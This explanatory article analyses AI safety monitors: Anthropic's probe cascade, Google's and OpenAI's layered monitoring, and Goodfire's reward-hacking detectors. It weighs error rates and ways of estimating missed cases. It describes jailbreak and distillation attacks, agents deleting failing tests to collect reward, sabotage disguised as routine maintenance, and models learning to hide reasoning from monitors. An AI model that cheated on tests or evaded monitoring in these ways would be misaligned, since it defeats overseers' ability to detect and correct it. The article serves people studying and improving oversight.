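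In the conference version of their paper, published at ICLR 2026, Cunningham and colleagues lead with a 40-fold reduction in compute. That compares the final system with the single classifier for the whole exchange, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the cascade of two language models, the reduction is eightfold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the added compute as about 1% of the compute used to run Claude itself. The figures are consistent, since the first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

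The eightfold saving is almost exactly what one would expect if the probe used no compute. In the cascade of two language models, the first model used 77% of the compute because it processed all the traffic, and the second used the other 23% to process about 10% of it. Replacing the first model with a probe that used no compute would leave 23% of the cascade's 27.8%, or 6.4%. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the total to 3.5%, about an eighth of 27.8%.

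### What the refusal rate covers

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 but didn't act on the scores. The test therefore measured how the system would treat ordinary requests, but not how users would respond to refusals, for example by rewording a request until it got through.

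Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% rate as the share of all queries refused, whereas Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries may have been requests for help with weapons, so the false positive rate is probably a little lower than 0.05%.

The refusal rate is also a rate for the whole system. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 to the second stage, which would clear more than 99% of them, and the system would refuse about 500. If the probe blocked exchanges by itself at that threshold, it would refuse about 110 times as many.

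Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. Most of that drop did not come from the probe. The researchers' own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both systems without a probe refused less often than the final system does. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces the compute needed.

The researchers tested the probe alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information, though the testers were not trying to get past this probe. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block answers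 by itself.

### What the paid attackers found

The final system also faced live attackers, who spent about 1,736 hours on 198,000 attempts. They looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get the model to answer all eight questions about weapons in detail. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

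This is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one vulnerability is very little to base a comparison on. If the final system were as easy to break as the cascade without a probe, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even if it were as easy to break as the old system, this would happen about 12% of the time. The test conditions also differed, since the systems did not all protect the same version of Claude and the researchers changed the questions and payments between rounds.

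Paid testers can miss a universal jailbreak. No one in the bounty programme found one for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the programme later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic suggests probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible for attackers who can't see the activations or the probe's score. But the tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much of its resistance comes from the probe. The early image detectors also did well until attackers adapted to them.

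Some misuse may contain no exchange that a monitor should flag. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, describes such an attack. The attacker asks a well-protected model only harmless chemistry questions, then uses the answers to train an open model that has no safeguards. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the open model closed up to 71% of the gap to an unprotected frontier model on eight chemical weapons tasks. The Constitutional Classifiers refused 99.9% of direct questions about synthesis, but training on answers about topics such as soap-making still closed 49% of the gap. A monitor that scores one exchange at a time could stop this attack only by blocking ordinary chemistry questions.

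### Monitors that put activations into words

Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes for its interpretability team that these tools are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the results of natural language autoencoders depend on which layer the tool reads, and that broad themes recurring across its descriptions are more trustworthy than specific details. The review recommends using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means. A monitor that uses these descriptions could reasonably send a conversation to a reviewer, but an operator would have little reason to block an answer because of one alarming sentence.

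The statement is a judgement about reliability, not a measurement, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate how often these monitors detect something that a probe or a text monitor would have missed.

### Google's probes in Gemini

*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has deployed cascades that begin with a probe. Kramár and colleagues did the research behind them, using probes that read one middle layer of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

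These probes process only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's system also scores the answer. The difference could matter for requests split into fragments. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable only after the model had begun to answer, because the answer put the fragments together in a way that looked like a cipher. Gemini's activations might contain signs of the hidden request before the answer begins, but nobody has published a test of this on live traffic. However, a monitor that reads only the input can stop a request before the model uses any compute to answer it.

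Kramár and colleagues report error rates from offline tests. They do not disclose which of their designs Google uses, what thresholds it sets, how often the deployed monitor raises an alarm or what happens to a user who triggers one. The offline results are good evidence that Google had a workable design, but not that the deployed version has the same error rates.

### OpenAI's layers

Anthropic's classifiers and Google's probes look for users who misuse a model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own agents for unauthorised actions. Activation probes form the first layer, called layer 0, followed by a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them and a further automated investigation. People respond to the findings, aiming to intervene before an incident gets worse.

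In a layered system like this, the later layers check the activity that the probes flag. An operator can also send them a random sample of unflagged activity.

OpenAI evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. A detection rate for the whole system is not the same as a detection rate for the probes. Suppose the probes detect a share d of harmful actions, the system samples a share s of the rest, and the later layers recognise a share r of the harmful actions they receive. The whole system then detects

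R = r[d + s(1 − d)]

If d is 60%, s is 5% and r is 90%, the system detects 56% of harmful actions. If the later layers were perfect, it would detect 62%, so even a very good reviewer cannot catch most of what the probes miss.

Random sampling is more likely to catch an incident that consists of many actions. If the system samples 5% of actions, each independently, it has about a 50% chance of sampling at least one of 14 actions and a 95% chance of sampling at least one of 59. A system with poor probes could therefore still have a high detection rate on recorded incidents, because sampling could catch most of the long ones even if the probes caught none. It would catch them late, though, and a single destructive action that the probes missed would have only a 5% chance of reaching the second layer.

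### How a random sample reveals misses

A random sample is more useful for measuring how well the probes work than for catching individual incidents. Suppose the agents take a million actions in a month, the probes flag 10,000 of them, and investigators confirm 140 of those as misbehaviour. The investigators can't calculate a detection rate from these numbers alone, because they don't know how many of the other 990,000 actions were misbehaviour.

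A 5% sample of the actions the probes did not flag contains 49,500 actions. If investigators confirm three of them as misbehaviour, the probes missed about 60 in total, because each sampled action represents about 20. The probes caught 140, so their estimated detection rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed actions runs from about 12 to 175, which corresponds to a detection rate between 44% and 92%. Even if the sample had contained no misbehaviour, the probes could still have missed up to about 60 actions. A month of sampling can therefore show that a monitor misses a large share of cases, but an operator needs much longer to show that it misses very few.

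The missed cases are also useful as training examples. A probe trained only on cases that earlier probes flagged will have the same blind spots, whereas a random sample can contain kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for.

The estimate depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions in the sample, the true number of misses is about twice the estimate. If they wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones, they produce about 50 false alarms alongside the three real cases, so someone has to investigate each flagged action before counting it. And if an agent disguises sabotage as routine maintenance well enough to fool both the probes and the reviewers, the estimate will omit it even if it is in the sample.

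Sampling also uses a lot of compute compared with a good probe. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, so adding a random 5% of the rest would raise the second classifier's load to 10.2% of traffic. An operator could reduce the compute needed by sampling more heavily among actions that score just below the threshold, then weighting each case to account for how likely it was to be chosen. But this makes it harder to find misbehaviour to which the probe gives a very low score, and those cases most need a second check.

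### Goodfire's monitors for sale

Goodfire's commercial monitors, from October 2026, are based on its research into reward hacking. They check a model's activations for signs that it is cheating at its task. The main customers would be companies that train agents, since a model whose cheating goes undetected in training learns to cheat.

Goodfire suggests that developers could pause a run when an alarm goes off, while the agent is still cheating, or collect the alarms to find broken or impossible tasks and fix them before training continues. The company is still researching how much these responses reduce cheating.

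Goodfire argues that some investigations cover too much text for people to read, and that having a second language model read it is slow and too expensive. It gives the example of an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. In that investigation, a false positive rate of even 0.01% per transcript would produce about 48,000 false alarms. A probe is cheap enough to score every transcript, but someone still has to review the alarms.

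The company's own figures for how often open models cheat on public benchmarks don't indicate how many alarms a customer would get or how many would be correct. The customer could find out by having people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged runs.

### Keeping verdicts out of training

A model trained against a monitor can learn to hide from it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports this in models penalised for thinking about cheating. Developers who want to keep using a monitor therefore have a reason not to base training rewards on its verdicts. OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the written reasoning it monitors, and its account of the layered system also covers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade detection.

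For example, an agent in training might delete a test that its program fails, then get its full reward because the remaining tests pass. If a probe flags the run, the policy is to record the alarm without changing the reward.

The drawback of this policy is that the developer knowingly reinforces cheating. The safest remedy is to repair the task, for example by making the tests read-only, because this removes the reward for cheating whether or not the probe detects it. But people have to find and fix each loophole, and some tasks have no reliable automatic test. Training may have to wait for the repair or continue with a known flaw.

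Discarding flagged runs creates much the same pressure as penalizing them, because training then reinforces only the cheating that the probe misses. A monitor's verdicts can also affect training indirectly. If a developer trains the next model on conversations that a deployed monitor allowed through, this selects for conversations that the monitor doesn't flag.

The pressure this creates depends on how often the developer uses the verdicts. Choosing the best of eight finished models by their monitor scores passes on at most three bits of information about the monitor. A yes-or-no verdict on each of 100,000 training runs can pass on up to 100,000 bits. A developer can therefore reasonably keep the monitor out of the reward but use it to decide whether to release a model, as long as they don't retrain and retest until the alarms stop.

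Another option is to train against one monitor and keep a different one for checking. In an encouraging experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a model learned to evade a word counter, but a probe they had kept out of training still flagged 96% of its runs. A probe and a word counter have little in common, however. Two probes on the same activations might respond to the same signal, and a model that learned to evade one could then evade both.

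Developers may depend more on activation monitors if written reasoning becomes less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it takes very seriously the decline in how well its monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and that it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. A developer who uses probes in training to reduce cheating now could lose them as a check on later models, when written reasoning might no longer be an adequate substitute.

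### Cases that leave no record

A working system's logs can show what a monitor costs, how often it raises an alarm and which alarms investigators confirm. They can't show its detection rate, because a harmful exchange that nobody flags or reports looks the same in the logs as a harmless one. A low refusal rate isn't evidence that a monitor detects harm, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a refusal rate of zero.

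For the same reason, a fall in the number of alarms may mean that misuse has declined, that attackers have found a way around the monitor, or that a model update has shifted the monitor's scores.

Random sampling and a second detector can both find missed cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The method takes little extra compute, and it is a kind of text monitor because it produces text.

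Self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that several layers of monitoring can miss misuse on that scale, although it doesn't show whether a probe was meant to detect that kind of misuse. Without self-assessment, the earlier monitors would have seemed more effective than they were.

On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude misuse that both miss.

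Two detectors can be used to estimate roughly how many cases both miss, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose one detector finds 120 cases of misuse and another finds 100, with 80 in common. The first has found 80% of the second's cases. If it finds the same share of all cases, there are 120 / 0.8 = 150 in total. Together the detectors have found 140, so about 10 remain. This assumes that their errors are independent. If both tend to miss the same well-disguised cases, more than 10 remain, possibly many more.

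Developers can also test a monitor on cases where they already know the correct answer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring in training and deployment with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed, so a monitor may do better on them than on incidents that went unnoticed. Simulated attacks avoid this problem but include only what the testers thought of.

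Outside reviewers depend on what the developer chooses to show them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, and they did not have the level of access that Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators.
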